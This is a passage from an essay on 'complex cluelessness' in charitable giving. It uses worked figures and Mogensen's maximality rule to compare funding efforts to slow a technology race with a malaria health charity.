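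Slowing a race could easily be a case of complex cluelessness. A delay gives safety researchers more time, but it might also help a more careless rival or postpone medical discoveries that would save millions of people. Suppose that if the gift changes anything, it does either the expected good or an equal amount of harm, and that any chance of harm between 20 and 70 per cent is consistent with the evidence. On average, the gift then saves 522 lives if the chance of harm is 20 per cent and causes 348 deaths if it is 70 per cent.

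If no number in the range is better supported than the rest, we can't use expected value to choose between the options. Adding a small certain benefit doesn't help. If the gift were also certain to save 50 people, the range would be from 572 lives saved to 298 lost, which is no easier to compare with 220. Cluelessness differs in this way from a tie, which any small benefit would break.

Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) examines a rule for such cases, under which an option is permissible unless another is better on every probability the evidence allows. This rule permits a donor to fund either work to reduce the arms race or the health charity, because the first does better if the chance of harm is 20 per cent and the second does better if it is 70 per cent.

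The simplest reply is that donors have to act anyway, so they should settle on a best guess. In this example, donating to reduce the arms race is better than donating to the health charity if the chance of harm is below about 37 per cent. But a thoughtful person might estimate 35 per cent one day and 40 the next, with no new evidence, and so send $1 million to a different cause. A best guess is still useful if it is far from 37 per cent. Someone who thinks the chance of harm is around 10 per cent, and can't imagine evidence that would push it above 30, isn't clueless in the relevant sense.

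Donors can also look for work that is more clearly helpful than harmful. Setting up a way for two governments to warn each other of accidents seems less likely to backfire than campaigning for one of them to pause. Donors can also fund research on the effects of slowing a race, which might narrow the range of plausible effects, though no study seems likely to settle what happens over centuries.

Proven charities have the same problem. A child saved from malaria grows up, earns money and perhaps has children, which affects population and economic growth and might slightly affect the pace of dangerous technology. Both Greaves and Mogensen discuss malaria charities for this reason. Mogensen argues that if long-run effects matter most and nobody can estimate them, a donor may not be required to prefer the Against Malaria Foundation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously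 ill children. The trials behind GiveWell's estimates don't resolve this, because they measure deaths over a few years and not long-run effects.

Many people would set aside the effects they can't judge and decide based on the rest. This strengthens the case for the health charity more than the case for reducing the arms race. The health charity still saves about 220 people when its unknown long-run effects are ignored, whereas the main effect of donating to reduce the race may itself be in doubt. A donor who ignores the distant future when judging mosquito nets also has to ignore it when judging the race, and so can't count the trillion people who might live if a catastrophe is avoided.
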